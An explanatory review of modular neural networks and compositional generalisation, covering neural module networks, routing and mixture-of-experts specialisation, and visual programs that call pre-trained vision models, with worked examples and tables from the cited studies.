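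Each Vector-NMN module reads the image, adjusts its processing to its own name and the outputs it receives, and passes on only the largest value of each feature across all positions. Its output is a short list of numbers with no spatial grid. Modules in two control versions also had access to the image, and one version shared weights between modules as Vector-NMN does, but both passed on whole blocks of features and neither generalised as well. The smaller output doesn't make the modules easier to interpret, but it seems to be why Vector-NMN generalised better, perhaps because it leaves less room for details that only modules trained together can use.

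The third column adds the errors of the layout predictor. With "and", accuracy drops from 86.3% to 32.5%, although the modules are the same. NS-VQA, which learns only to predict layouts and runs them as ordinary code, scored 100% on CLEVR but 33.3% on the "and" questions. So a system whose steps work in any combination can still fail because it can't translate a new kind of question into those steps.

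Further training on 36 questions from each of the seven sets recovered much of the lost accuracy. Vector-NMN rose to 87.8% on the "and" questions when the layouts were supplied, but reached only 40.8% when it had to search for them, because the search almost never tried the right one. MAC, which doesn't use layouts, improved to 93.0% on the same questions but remained at 80.7% and 83.3% on the two comparison sets, where Vector-NMN scored about 98%.

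### How finely to divide the work

A designer can use one module for everything, one for each kind of subtask (one for all colours, another for all shapes) or one for each subtask (red, blue, cube). D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, compared these options at three stages: the image encoder that computes the features, the modules in the layout, and the classifier that gives the answer. They supplied correct layouts throughout.

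Their first dataset, VQA-MNIST, shows the ten handwritten digits in five colours, three sizes and three levels of brightness, giving 450 combinations. The networks were trained on only some of these. All were nearly perfect on familiar combinations and much worse on new ones. The best designs had a separate image encoder for each kind of subtask, and sometimes beat a single shared encoder by about 15 percentage points. Dividing everything by individual subtask worked less well than dividing by kind, and dividing only the classifier didn't help. Training on ten times as many pictures of the same combinations made no difference.

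A separate encoder may help because one used only for colour questions is less likely to mix shape into its features. D'Amario and colleagues mention earlier work on object recognition in which networks generalised better when single neurons responded to one property regardless of the others. That finding is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

They also made SQOOP harder. In the original, any characters can appear together in a picture, and only the training questions leave out some pairs. In their version, each training picture contains just the two characters in its question, so a character appears only with the one it is paired with in the training questions.

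| Characters per picture | MAC | FiLM | Tree, Find modules | Tree, Residual modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 84% | 70% | 99.8% | 99.96% |
| Two | 66% | 77% | 84% | 88.5% |

The tree-structured network lost its near-perfect score even though its layout and word assignment were still correct. Its success on the original SQOOP depended partly on training pictures in which every character appeared with a variety of other characters.

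A third test used a split of CLEVR called CoGenT. In training, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the test, the two shapes swap colours. Vector-NMN's accuracy fell from 98.0% with the training colours to 73.2% with the swapped ones. A version with a separate encoder for each kind of subtask did worse with the training colours (94.4%) but better with the swapped ones (77.3%). Questions about an object's shape were the hardest, at 40% for the original and 52% for the new version. A module that told cubes from cylinders by colour alone would get only the spheres right in the test, and so would score about a third if the shapes are equally common. The original's 40% suggests that its shape module mostly relied on colour in a similar way. MAC and FiLM, which have no modules, did no better, scoring 35–36% on these questions.

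On CLOSURE, the more finely divided version, with separate encoders, scored lower than the original Vector-NMN on all seven sets, for example 70.3% instead of 91.5% on the first "or" set. D'Amario and colleagues suggest that with more modules, a new layout produces a network that differs more from those seen in training. If they are right, the best division depends on whether the new combinations occur in the pictures or in the sequence of steps. This was their only experiment with new layouts, and they call it a pilot, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

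### Modules that divide up the picture

A recent test on SQOOP used modules with neither names nor a layout. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, introduced SyncNet, in which six modules compete for regions of the picture and then exchange messages in eight steps. Besides its content, each module has a phase, an arrow z of length 1 whose direction changes from step to step. The phases determine who hears whom:

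`received by module k = (1/M) × Σ_{j≠k} message_j × ⟨z_j, z_k⟩`

M is the number of other participants, and ⟨z_j, z_k⟩ is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if opposite. The idea comes from a debated hypothesis in neuroscience that groups of neurons communicate best when they are synchronized. A separate head module receives the question but not the picture, takes part in the exchange and produces the answer.

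With one, two and four partners, SyncNet answered 72.9%, 81.1% and 96.3% of the new questions correctly. These scores are 5.1, 3.9 and 5.9 points above the next best network in the comparison, which included FiLM and a transformer. With eight or more partners, the better networks scored about the same. Willems and colleagues left out neural module networks because those had needed a layout and word assignment supplied by hand. They also left out MAC, whose 2018 results correspond to higher scores than SyncNet's, 86.3% with one partner and 90.8% with two. That comparison is rough because the training set-ups differ, but SyncNet's lead is only over the networks that Willems and colleagues chose to test.

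They then changed parts of the network, either before retraining it or after training. The table shows the effect on new questions with one partner, where a fall of about 23 points means the network is guessing.

| Change | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| **Before training** | |
| No learned preference for particular regions | −22.9 |
| All modules share the same update weights | −5.9 |
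| Phases, with a softmax to combine messages | −3.6 |
| Addresses computed from content instead of phases | −2.7 |
| Direct attention between modules, based on content | −0.4 |
| **After training** | |
| Phases fixed at their starting values | −22.8 |
| All phases identical | −24.2 |
| Starting phases exchanged between modules | −1.9 |
| Regions and phases exchanged together | −23.2 |

A trained SyncNet can't work without its changing phases. But a network that learned from the start to address messages by content did about as well, within the variation between runs, so synchrony isn't necessary. These versions share a stable division of the picture among separate modules, and Willems and colleagues credit that division for the result.

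The evidence for their explanation is weaker than the evidence against synchrony. Sharing the update weights lowered performance by 5.9 points, but it also left the network with fewer parameters. Training failed altogether without the regional preference, so the division was needed for learning, but this doesn't show what the modules did once they had it. The last row shows that the modules aren't interchangeable. This could mean that each one is tied to its own part of the picture, since a module with a portable function might be expected to work on another region. Willems and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't show what any module computes.

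### Larger models and uncontrolled training data

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a 2026 review, still treats the idea that reusable components improve generalisation as a hypothesis. It cites encouraging results in structured settings, such as systems that learn to add short numbers and can then add longer ones. It also calls for tests of how much the benefit depends on the built-in knowledge being valid in the new setting. In the SQOOP experiments, the built-in knowledge was the tree layout of the modules.

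Recent work finds that structure can also help ordinary vision networks generalize to new combinations of known concepts. Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 models and tested them on such combinations. Their design, the Attribute Invariant Network, improved accuracy by 23.43% over the baselines. It needed 16% more parameters, compared with 600% more for a network with fully separate parts.

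General vision-language models train on images from the web, so researchers cannot set the number of partners per object as they can in SQOOP. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that many plausible pairings of objects and properties are rare or absent even in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. Such gaps push models towards memorising frequent pairings, much as training with a single partner per object did on SQOOP.

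*Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Boulbarss, 2025) tested three pre-trained models, CLIP, ViLT and Diffusion Classifier, on held-out pairings of colours or relations with objects. ViLT was by far the best with two objects, but none of the three could reliably combine relations with objects, the skill SQOOP tests. All three are small and old by 2026 standards, so the results don't show how the latest models would do. *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (2026) notes that models with extensive pre-training have succeeded on some questions with new combinations. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) finds that scale and suitable practice make networks better at recombining what they have learned, though small changes to the input can still alter their behaviour unexpectedly. A supposedly new combination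 may also have appeared in a large model's training data, so the model's successes are harder to interpret than those of a small network trained on 144 questions.

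## What do modules learn when nobody assigns them a task?

A routing network consists of a router and a set of unnamed modules. The router is a learned component that decides which modules process each input. The same training on final answers shapes both the router's choices and what each module computes. With no names to start from, researchers have to work out after training what each module does.

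### How a router selects modules

The most common design runs a few modules side by side and adds up their outputs. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, give the general form for N modules, E_1 to E_N:

```
s = R(x)                 the router R gives each module a score
g_i > 0                  for the selected modules, computed from s
g_i = 0                  for all the others
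y = Σ g_i · E_i(x)       the weighted sum of the outputs
```

Suppose four modules get scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the system keeps the two with the highest scores. A softmax over those two scores gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73 · E_1(x) + 0.27 · E_2(x). The other two modules don't run, which saves computation.

The alternative is a chain, in which each module works on the output of the one before. Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation*, describe it as a loop:

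```
h_0 = x
h_t = f_a(h_{t−1}),   where a = router(h_{t−1}, m)
```

At each step, the router reads the current state h and picks one module f_a, until it picks "stop". The symbol m stands for optional extra information, such as a task label.

A chain resembles a layout over named modules, but a record of it is much less informative. A reader of `filter[black](find[dog])` knows what each output should look like and can check it, whereas "module 4, then module 2" shows only which modules ran and in what order. Module-wise faithfulness, the measure used for named modules, is undefined for a chain because its modules have no names to specify the correct output.

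### How modules collapse

Like a layout predictor trained from scratch, a router starts by choosing among untrained modules. This often leads to module collapse, in which the router sends nearly all inputs to one or a few modules. Rosenbaum and colleagues illustrate this collapse with data that follow two straight lines.

This version uses invented numbers. Positive inputs follow the line y = 3x and negative inputs follow y = x. Training uses x = 1 and x = −1 equally often. Each module multiplies its input by one number w, and the loss is the squared error. One module with w = 3 and another with w = 1 would solve the problem perfectly.

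| Module | Starting w | Loss at x = 1 | Loss at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Red | −1 | 16 | 4 |
| Yellow | 6 | 9 | 25 |

1. Green has the lowest loss for both inputs, so the router sends both to green.
2. Training therefore changes only green. One input pulls its w towards 3 and the other towards 1, and w settles at 2, where the loss is 1 for each input.
3. Red and yellow are as bad as they were at the start, so green remains the best choice for both inputs and the routing never changes.

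Red could handle the negative inputs perfectly if it were trained on them. But with a step size of 0.1, its loss at x = −1 on successive tries would be 4.00, 2.56, 1.64, 1.05 and 0.67, so it would not beat green's loss of 1 until the fifth try. A router that selects red once or twice and then returns to green stops training red too early for it to overtake green, even though the router's assessment of the modules is correct at every step.

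### Keeping the other modules in use

The direct remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing a module that doesn't currently look best. But exploration also trains modules on inputs that don't suit them, so Rosenbaum and colleagues reduce the modules' step size on any route that includes exploratory choices. In the simplest version of their formula, one exploratory choice in a route of three choices cuts the step size to two thirds of its usual value.

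A designer can also change the router's reward. Rosenbaum and colleagues describe an extra reward for choosing module a:

`R(a) = (α / t) · C(a)`

Here C(a) is the share of recent inputs for which the router chose module a, and t is the length of the route. An early version used a positive α to encourage different tasks to share modules, but this could make collapse worse. A negative α penalises popular modules, which encourages the router to use a wider range of them.

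Load balancing adds a term to the training loss that penalizes uneven use of the modules. One common penalty is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the modules' average routing weights divided by their mean. It is 0.79 if three modules have average weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and 0 if their average weights are equal.

Too much freedom in routing causes the opposite problem. Three modules that multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8 can produce 19 different slopes in chains of up to three steps. If the router can choose a different chain for every input, it can fit a separate line to each small group of training points, including their noise, and the model will predict poorly on new data.

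Giving the router a task label instead of the input reduces both risks. Rosenbaum and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs whose classes fall into broad groups, and on a language task with three possible answers. Several training methods worked when the router received the group or task label. When a single router had only the input and could choose the length of the chain, performance on the photographs was no better than guessing. On the language task it was 0%, because the router kept choosing a fourth answer that existed only for technical reasons. Fixing the maximum length and using a separate router for each step let two methods learn without collapsing, but they still performed about 30% below networks with labels. The labels already grouped the inputs, which was part of what the router was supposed to learn.

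### Why balanced use isn't enough

A router that picks modules at random uses them all equally, yet gives them no reason to differ. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore measure collapse and specialisation separately. Their data follow R equally common rules, and their networks have R modules. With p(m) as module m's share of the routing weight and p(m, r) as the joint share of module m and rule r, two of their measures are:

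```
worst-case collapse         = 1 − R · min p(m)

inverse mutual information  = 1 − (1 / log R) · Σ p(m, r) · log( p(m, r) / (p(m) · p(r)) )
```

Both range from 0 (good) to 1 (bad). The first depends only on the least-used module. The second is 0 when you can always identify the rule from the module, and 1 when the module gives no information about the rule. The table shows both for two rules and two modules.

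| Module 1's share of rule A | Module 1's share of rule B | Collapse | Inverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

In the first three rows, each module does half the work, so a load-balancing penalty can't distinguish perfect specialisation from random routing. Mittal and colleagues use two further measures of specialisation. Alignment is the distance between the actual routing and the nearest one-to-one assignment of modules to rules. Adaptation tests whether the modules' shares of the work change to match the rules' frequencies when some rules become more common than others.

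All of these measures describe which inputs reach a module, not what the module computes from them. Two modules could handle different rules and still compute much the same thing. A single module in these networks can also switch between rules, because it receives the rule as part of its input.

### Learned routing against the true rule

Mittal and colleagues use synthetic data in their experiments, so they know which rule produced each answer. In the simplest task, an input consists of two random numbers, x1 and x2, and a rule c, and the answer is `α_c · x1 + β_c · x2`. If one rule is 2x1 + x2 and another is x1 − x2, the numbers 1 and 2 give 4 under the first and −1 under the second. Another task uses sequences in which the rule at each position determines which other positions to look up and how to combine their values. In a third, the rule determines how a running state changes at each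 step. Each task has one version in which the model predicts the number and one in which it predicts only the sign.

They compared four kinds of network with roughly equal numbers of parameters.

| Network | How it weights its modules |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | no modules: one network receives the numbers and the rule |
| Modular | learned weights that depend on the numbers and the rule |
| Modular-op | learned weights that depend only on the rule |
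| GT-Modular | the true rule selects its own module ("GT" is for "ground truth") |

With enough capacity, a Modular network can represent everything that a GT-Modular network can, including perfect routing. Any shortfall therefore comes from training.

The researchers trained about 20,000 networks on 2 to 32 rules. GT-Modular performed best in most comparisons and also learned faster. Modular networks generally beat Monolithic ones, but often only slightly, and with few rules the Monolithic networks were about as good or sometimes better. With more rules, perfect routing helped more, but the learned routers collapsed more and specialised less. They specialised more than random routing did, but far less than GT-Modular.

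Modular-op networks, whose routers receive only the rule and not the numbers, collapsed less than Modular ones and specialised marginally better, so part of the problem is that routers use irrelevant parts of the input. But even the Modular-op routers did not reliably learn to give each rule its own module.

This is strong evidence that ordinary training can miss a good division of labour even when one exists and would improve the answers. Although Mittal and colleagues studied many networks, the scope is limited because all of them used soft weights, which let every module contribute to every answer. They also did not tune the training settings or add a load-balancing penalty, which they suggest as one possible remedy.

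### Clean divisions that training misses

Krishnamurthy and Watkins, in *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks* (2021), looked for the same failure in image classification. They call the router a gate and the modules experts. They consider a division interpretable if the gate sends each class to one expert, because a person can then attribute an error either to the gate or to that expert.

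On a toy problem with six clusters of points, the standard weighted-sum design divided the classes cleanly between two experts in every run, while three other designs did so inconsistently. With handwritten digits and five experts, even the standard design failed to divide the classes cleanly. The network was accurate, but it used only three experts, sent most images to one of them, and divided the 7s and 9s between two. When the researchers mixed pictures of clothing with digits, one expert handled both sandals and the digit 4.

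Krishnamurthy and Watkins tested whether a clean division is harder to learn or less accurate. They trained each of five experts on one pair of digits, such as 0 and 1, and then trained a gate to choose among them, which it learned to do correctly. They froze this clean gate, trained five new experts with it, and compared them with new experts trained under the gate from the messy network. The experts trained with the clean gate learned the digits faster and made fewer errors. On the mixture of clothing and digits, they again made fewer errors, with about the same training loss.

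So a clean division was possible without losing accuracy. The comparison may slightly overstate how well that division works, because the researchers chose pairs that are easy to tell apart and avoided confusing ones such as 3 and 8, which left the hard distinctions to the gate. They also observed the extreme case, in which an expert gives the same class for every input and the gate does all the classification. Such an expert is easy to label, but someone who studied only the experts would learn nothing about how the network tells classes apart.

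Krishnamurthy and Watkins think the fastest-learning experts take most of the training data and leave too little for the rest. When they gave one of two experts a higher learning rate on the toy problem, it took more of the data throughout training. A load-balancing penalty evened out the use of the experts on both image datasets. However, the gate still did not divide the classes cleanly, since it split the 7s between two experts and the 2s between two.

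### When separate structure gives separate functions

Designers can also try to force specialisation by limiting the connections between modules. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tested this in conditions that should favour specialisation. The network has two modules of 25 neurons and no router. Each module receives a different handwritten digit. The network must name one digit if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if not. Each module can recognise its own digit, and the only information it needs from the other module is whether the other digit is odd or even.

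The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually exist. For this network, the usual measure of structural modularity is

`Q = (1 − p) / (2 · (1 + p))`

which is 0 when every connection exists and approaches 0.5 when none does. They then measured function in three ways:

- They trained a small extra network to read each digit from a module's internal state.
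- They disabled one module and measured how much worse such a network then read each digit.
- They held one digit fixed, varied the other, and checked how similar a module's states remained.

All three measures gave similar results. Specialisation was weak even at a Q of 0.4, which counts as very modular. At that value, p is 0.11, so about 70 of the 625 possible connections remain in each direction, far more than are needed to convey one fact about odd and even. Specialisation rose sharply only when the modules were almost completely separate.

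Three other conditions mattered:

- **Separable inputs.** Specialisation was weaker when the two digits were often the same, because one digit then gave away the other. It was stronger when the modules received letters from two different sets.
- **Limited resources.** Fewer neurons or connections made specialisation stronger.
- **Access to the inputs.** When both modules saw both digits, specialisation was much weaker. It appeared mainly when the modules were so small that one couldn't recognise both digits by itself.

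This last case most resembles a typical module network, where `find[dog]` and `filter[black]` receive the same image features. The result suggests that making modules smaller could help separate their functions, though a system that answers questions about photographs is much more complex than two small modules that read digits.

Specialisation also changed over time. In networks with many connections between modules, it fell as soon as the modules began to exchange information. A module that carries information about one digit at the first step and about both digits at the third has no single function to be named after.

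Béna and Goodman acknowledge that by measuring only the two modules they built, they might miss functions spread across both. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* describes a method for identifying the weights responsible for a particular function without starting from fixed modules. The method learns a mask that keeps or removes individual weights.

### Making modules compete for inputs

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, create modules inside an ordinary image classifier without a separate router. They divide the 512 neurons of a layer into modules and measure how strongly each module responds to an image. The network keeps the module with the strongest response and sets the others to zero. A softmax also turns the responses into probabilities q, which appear in an extra term in the training loss:

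`routing loss = average over images of H(q) − H(average q)`

H is the entropy. The first term is low when each image is routed to one module with high probability, and the second lowers the loss when the modules are used evenly over a batch. With two images and two modules, the routing loss is 0 − 0.69 = −0.69 if each image is routed to a different module with near certainty. It rises to 0 if both images go to the same module, or if each image is equally likely to go to either, so minimising the loss discourages both collapse and indecision. The loss doesn't use the class labels, so it would be just as low if one module handled bright pictures and the other dark ones.

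The modules still came to correspond partly to classes. The table shows results for ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with four modules in the second of three hidden layers. The last column measures how much the selected module reveals about the class, with a maximum of about 1.39.

| Network | Accuracy | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| Weights pushed into separate clusters | 57.7% | 0.05 |
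| Competing modules | 57.8% | 0.65 |

The network sent classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, to the same module about three times as often as chance would predict. It used all four modules almost equally. A version with a separately trained router did about as well with four modules, but with 16 modules it reached 51.0% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for the competing modules.

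Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that handled it most often. To test whether the modules mattered for the classes assigned to them, they disabled each module and measured the loss of accuracy in percentage points. For comparison, they did the same with blocks of neurons in an ordinary network.

| Network | Layer | Loss on the module's own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference |
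|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Competing modules | second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary | third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Competing modules | third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

In the third layer, the competing modules were clearly more specific to their classes. In the second, they were almost exactly as specific as in the ordinary network, even though the choice of module carried about 18 times as much information about the class. Measuring that information is therefore a poor substitute for disabling a module and observing the effect.

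Another of their tests shows that modules can specialise without becoming independent. They trained a version with the same routing loss but left all the modules running. Its responses also came to reflect the classes, but its accuracy fell badly when they kept only the strongest module, because the modules had learned to rely on one another. Only training with one active module at a time taught each module to work without the others in its layer.

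A designer can also decide the division in advance. Rossigneux and Haroun contrast their method with gradient routing, a 2024 method in which the designer's masks control which parts of a network learn from which data. The digit experts that Krishnamurthy and Watkins trained in pairs are a simple case of the same idea.

### Experts in language models

The most widely used routing networks are mixture-of-experts language models. In many of their layers, a router chooses a few modules, called experts, for each token (a word or part of a word). OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts per token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128. Developers adopted this design mainly to save computation, and researchers disagree about whether the experts have functions that people can describe.

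Herbst and colleagues argue that they do. The researchers used a language model to write a one-sentence description of each of several hundred experts, based on 20 passages to which the expert had contributed strongly. A second language model then used the description to tell ten new passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were. Most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8. Accepting every passage would score 0.67, so the descriptions were informative but less precise than the figure may suggest.

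The functions were mostly narrow. One expert helps close brackets in LaTeX, and another helps complete chemical names after fragments such as "amine". Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in small tasks rather than in whole subjects such as biology.

They also checked 30 experts in OLMoE with new sentences written from the descriptions. For example, in the phrase "the elephant in the room", they calculated how much an expert active at the second "the" contributed to predicting "room". The expert was usually among the top eight contributors in its layer, but only eight experts run for each token, so this shows little more than that the router chose it. The useful evidence is that the router chose the expert consistently on matching sentences but left it out 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts. Random choice would leave it out 87.5% of the time. Herbst and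 colleagues call this test causal, but they calculated the contributions without disabling any expert.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, are more sceptical. They grouped questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into nine subject areas and recorded the routing in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In all three models, a small group of experts received most of the routing weight in every area. To compare two areas, they divided the number of top experts that the areas share by the number that appear in either. Two areas that each have eight top experts and share seven would score 7/9, or 0.78. The average was 0.87 in each model, so the areas used nearly the same experts.

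Some of this overlap may come from the test format. By default, Wang and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions may end similarly whatever their subject.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. An expert that handles conjunctions or closes brackets has a narrow function, but it is useful for texts on law, biology and mathematics alike. Wang and colleagues found that the shared experts mostly support grammar and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts handle knowledge of particular subjects. Their result counts against one expert per subject, but not against experts with describable functions. Confirming those functions would still require disabling the experts and checking that the model loses the described abilities and no others.

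## What is gained by using modules whose behaviour is fixed or tested beforehand?

Module networks and routing networks train all their parts together, and researchers have to find out afterwards what each part does. Alternatively, before a part joins the system, a programmer can write its operation as code, or researchers can train it alone on labelled examples and measure how often it is right. The part then keeps that behaviour unless someone trains it further on the system's final answers.

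### A list of objects and ordinary code

Neural-Symbolic VQA (NS-VQA; Yi et al., 2018) answers questions about CLEVR's computer-generated scenes in three stages. An image network lists each object's shape, colour, size, material and position. A second network translates the question into a program. Ordinary code then runs the program on the list, without access to the image.

To answer "How many red cubes are there?", the code selects the red entries, then the cubes among them, and counts those cubes. The filter for red reads only the colour column, so it can't also pick out cubes. The image network learns from labelled objects, so "red" and "cube" can't swap roles, as "dog" and "black" could under training on final answers.

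Anyone who reads the code can see how the filtering and counting work. Researchers can also measure the image network's accuracy, at least on scenes like CLEVR's, because CLEVR's generator records every object and they can compare the network's lists with those records. It remains unclear how the network recognises a cube or how the question is translated. The translation step is where NS-VQA failed on CLOSURE's new "and" questions.

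According to Sarkar, Yu and Idris (2025) in *Reasoning in Computer Vision*, rules applied to symbols are easy to trace and verify, but the system needs annotated objects and attributes, which are often hard to extract from pixels. The annotations also cover only the properties that the designer thought of, so a system that records only shapes and colours cannot tell whether a bus is full.

### Programs that call ready-made models

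In VisProg and ViperGPT, both from 2023, the parts settled beforehand are the ready-made vision models that the language model's program calls. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language Agent System for Compositional Reasoning*, explain that ViperGPT writes Python code, while VisProg writes a more structured script that calls external modules. Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, use a set of functions adapted from ViperGPT. With those functions, a program for "Are all the dogs black?" could look like this:

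```
dogs   = picture.find("dog")
black  = [d for d in dogs if d.verify_property("dog", "black")]
answer = "yes" if len(black) == len(dogs) else "no"
```

The `find` function calls an object detector, Grounding DINO. Other functions use CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase, and BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures.

The rest is ordinary code, and a reader can find mistakes in it. This program, for example, answers "yes" for a picture without dogs, because both counts are 0. But the detector's behaviour is known only from tests on labelled photographs, which may not cover the phrase in the program. According to *Self Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis* (2024), a detector may easily find a "white mug" but have trouble with a "microwaveable mug", and a question-answering model may handle "is the car blue?" but fail on "is the car not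 blue?" The language model has to write programs that avoid such weaknesses, though often nobody knows exactly what they are.

Code can also hide a failed step. Xu and colleagues' system, VLAgent, has 21 modules, of which six call pre-trained models and 15 run ordinary Python. Its CROP module crops the picture to the first box in the list it receives, but returns the whole picture if the list is empty. If a program has to find a scarf and name its colour, and the detector misses the scarf, CROP passes on the whole picture and the next module names a colour from that, with no error message.

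The choice of program is the least settled part. People can read each program, but they cannot test them all in advance because the language model writes a new one for every question.

### Operations that are exact by construction

A neural network can also compute an operation exactly if someone works out its weights instead of training them. Leon (2026), in *Modular Neural Computer*, builds small networks this way and connects them to an external memory. The module for comparing two numbers uses the identity

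`min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|) / 2`

For 5 and 3, this gives (8 − 2) / 2 = 3. A network can compute the absolute value |x| exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU is a standard network operation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. To find the smallest of 5, 3 and 4, the system runs four steps.

| Step | Active module | Smallest so far | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | initialise | 5 | 2 |
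| 2 | update | min(5, 3) = 3 | 3 |
| 3 | update | min(3, 4) = 3 | 4 |
| 4 | stop | 3 | |

At every step, each module receives the same numbers and its own gate, which is 1 for the active module and 0 for the others. A module with a gate of 0 outputs 0, so the sum of all the outputs is exactly the active module's result. The record of which module ran is therefore accurate, unlike in Stack-NMN, where the displayed module may have contributed only half of a map.

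The evidence here is a proof that the final result is right for any list that fits in the memory, because after each update the memory holds the smallest number read so far. Leon contrasts this with a trained network of an earlier design, which learned to find the minimum of short lists but didn't work reliably on much longer ones. The memory lookup is very slightly inexact because it uses a softmax, which gives every cell some weight. The scores are divided by 0.0001, so another cell gets e^−10,000 times the weight of the right one.

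The drawback is that a person has to supply the algorithm. Leon's most complex example finds the shortest route through a graph of seven points, but the weights encode the search for that one graph, so a different graph would need new weights. The system has no perception, and Leon reports no benchmark scores. If a detector supplied the sizes of three dogs, these modules would always find the smallest number, even if the sizes were wrong.

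### How errors add up

Suppose a program has five steps, each of which is right for 95% of inputs. If the errors are independent, all five are right with probability

`0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.774`

or 77% of the time. With ten steps, the figure is 60%. For five steps to be all right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99% of the time.

Independent errors are close to the worst case. The five error rates add up to 25%, so all five steps are right at least 75% of the time. If the steps all fail on the same pictures, all five are right 95% of the time. Real accuracy probably falls in between, because a dark or crowded photograph makes every step harder. In this invented example, one picture in ten is hard, and errors are independent within the hard and easy groups.

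| Pictures | Each step is right | All five steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (90% of pictures) | 99% | 95% |
| Hard (10% of pictures) | 59% | 7% |
| All | 95% | 86% |

The overall figure rises from 77% to 86%, but the program is almost useless on hard pictures. If half the pictures are hard once the system is in use, all five steps are right only 51% of the time, although no module has changed. Programs can also produce unfamiliar inputs. A model tested on whole photographs may do worse on the tight crops that an earlier step passes to it.

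Correlated errors do more damage when one model checks another. If three detectors are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is wrong 0.7% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, as often as a single detector.

A program that calls the same model twice is especially vulnerable to repeated errors. In an example from *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, a question-answering model wrongly reported popsicles in both pictures of a pair, and the final answer was wrong. If the program had only checked whether the two pictures agreed, the two errors would have cancelled out and the answer would have been right.

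When errors cancel out, a program's answers are right more often than all its steps are. Suppose a yes-or-no program gets all five of its independent steps right 77.4% of the time and answers at random otherwise. Half of the random answers are right, which adds 11.3 percentage points and brings the program's accuracy to 88.7%. About one in eight of its right answers therefore rests on a faulty step.

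### Right answers from wrong programs

A program can give the right answer even when its logic is wrong. Xu and colleagues show a faulty program that GPT-3.5 wrote for the question "Do both the people have the same gender?" It locates the people, but then crops the first person twice and compares that person's gender with itself, so it always answers "yes". The right answer for this picture was "no", but the program would have been right about any picture of two girls or two boys.

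In *ViUniT* (2025), Panagopoulou and colleagues had two experienced Python programmers grade 100 programs that had answered questions from GQA correctly. According to the abstract, 33% of such programs are incorrect, but the detailed results in the supplement list 77% as "fully correct", which leaves 23%. The two figures could both be right if a third of the programs had some fault and 23% had a serious one, because the "fully correct" class includes programs whose average grade means the code "has some issues". The graders often disagreed (their agreement scored 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so these percentages are rough.

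These faults resemble the reasoning shortcuts of jointly trained modules, since wrong steps still produce the expected answers. But here a person can find the fault by reading a few lines of code.

### Testing programs on made-up pictures

Programmers normally check code with unit tests, which run it on inputs whose correct output they already know. ViUniT, the method of Panagopoulou and colleagues, generates such tests for visual programs:

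1. A language model reads the question and writes descriptions of possible pictures, each with the expected answer.
2. The system chooses five descriptions. It first covers the different possible answers and then adds the descriptions least like those it already has.
3. An image generator draws the five pictures.
4. Each of five candidate programs runs on all five pictures. It scores 1 for an expected answer, 0 for an unexpected one and −0.1 for a crash.
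5. The program with the highest average answers the original question.

For "Are there any plastic tables in the picture?", the expected answers were no, yes, no, yes and yes. One candidate looked for "plastic table" and answered "yes" every time, scoring 3 out of 5. Its logic is sound, so the detector probably matched any table. Another candidate answered "yes" if it found either plastic or a table, and it also scored 3. The winning candidate found the tables, then checked whether they were plastic, and gave all five expected answers.

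The tests therefore caught a fault in the logic and a program that reads well but requires more than the detector can do. They missed an error in the winning program, which loops through the tables but each time checks the whole picture for a plastic table instead of checking the current table. None of the five pictures exposed this error.

Among programs that gave the right answer, graders rated 86% "fully correct" with tests, up from 77% without them. With 100 programs in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The fall in programs rated incorrect, from 14% to 5%, is firmer evidence that the tests help.

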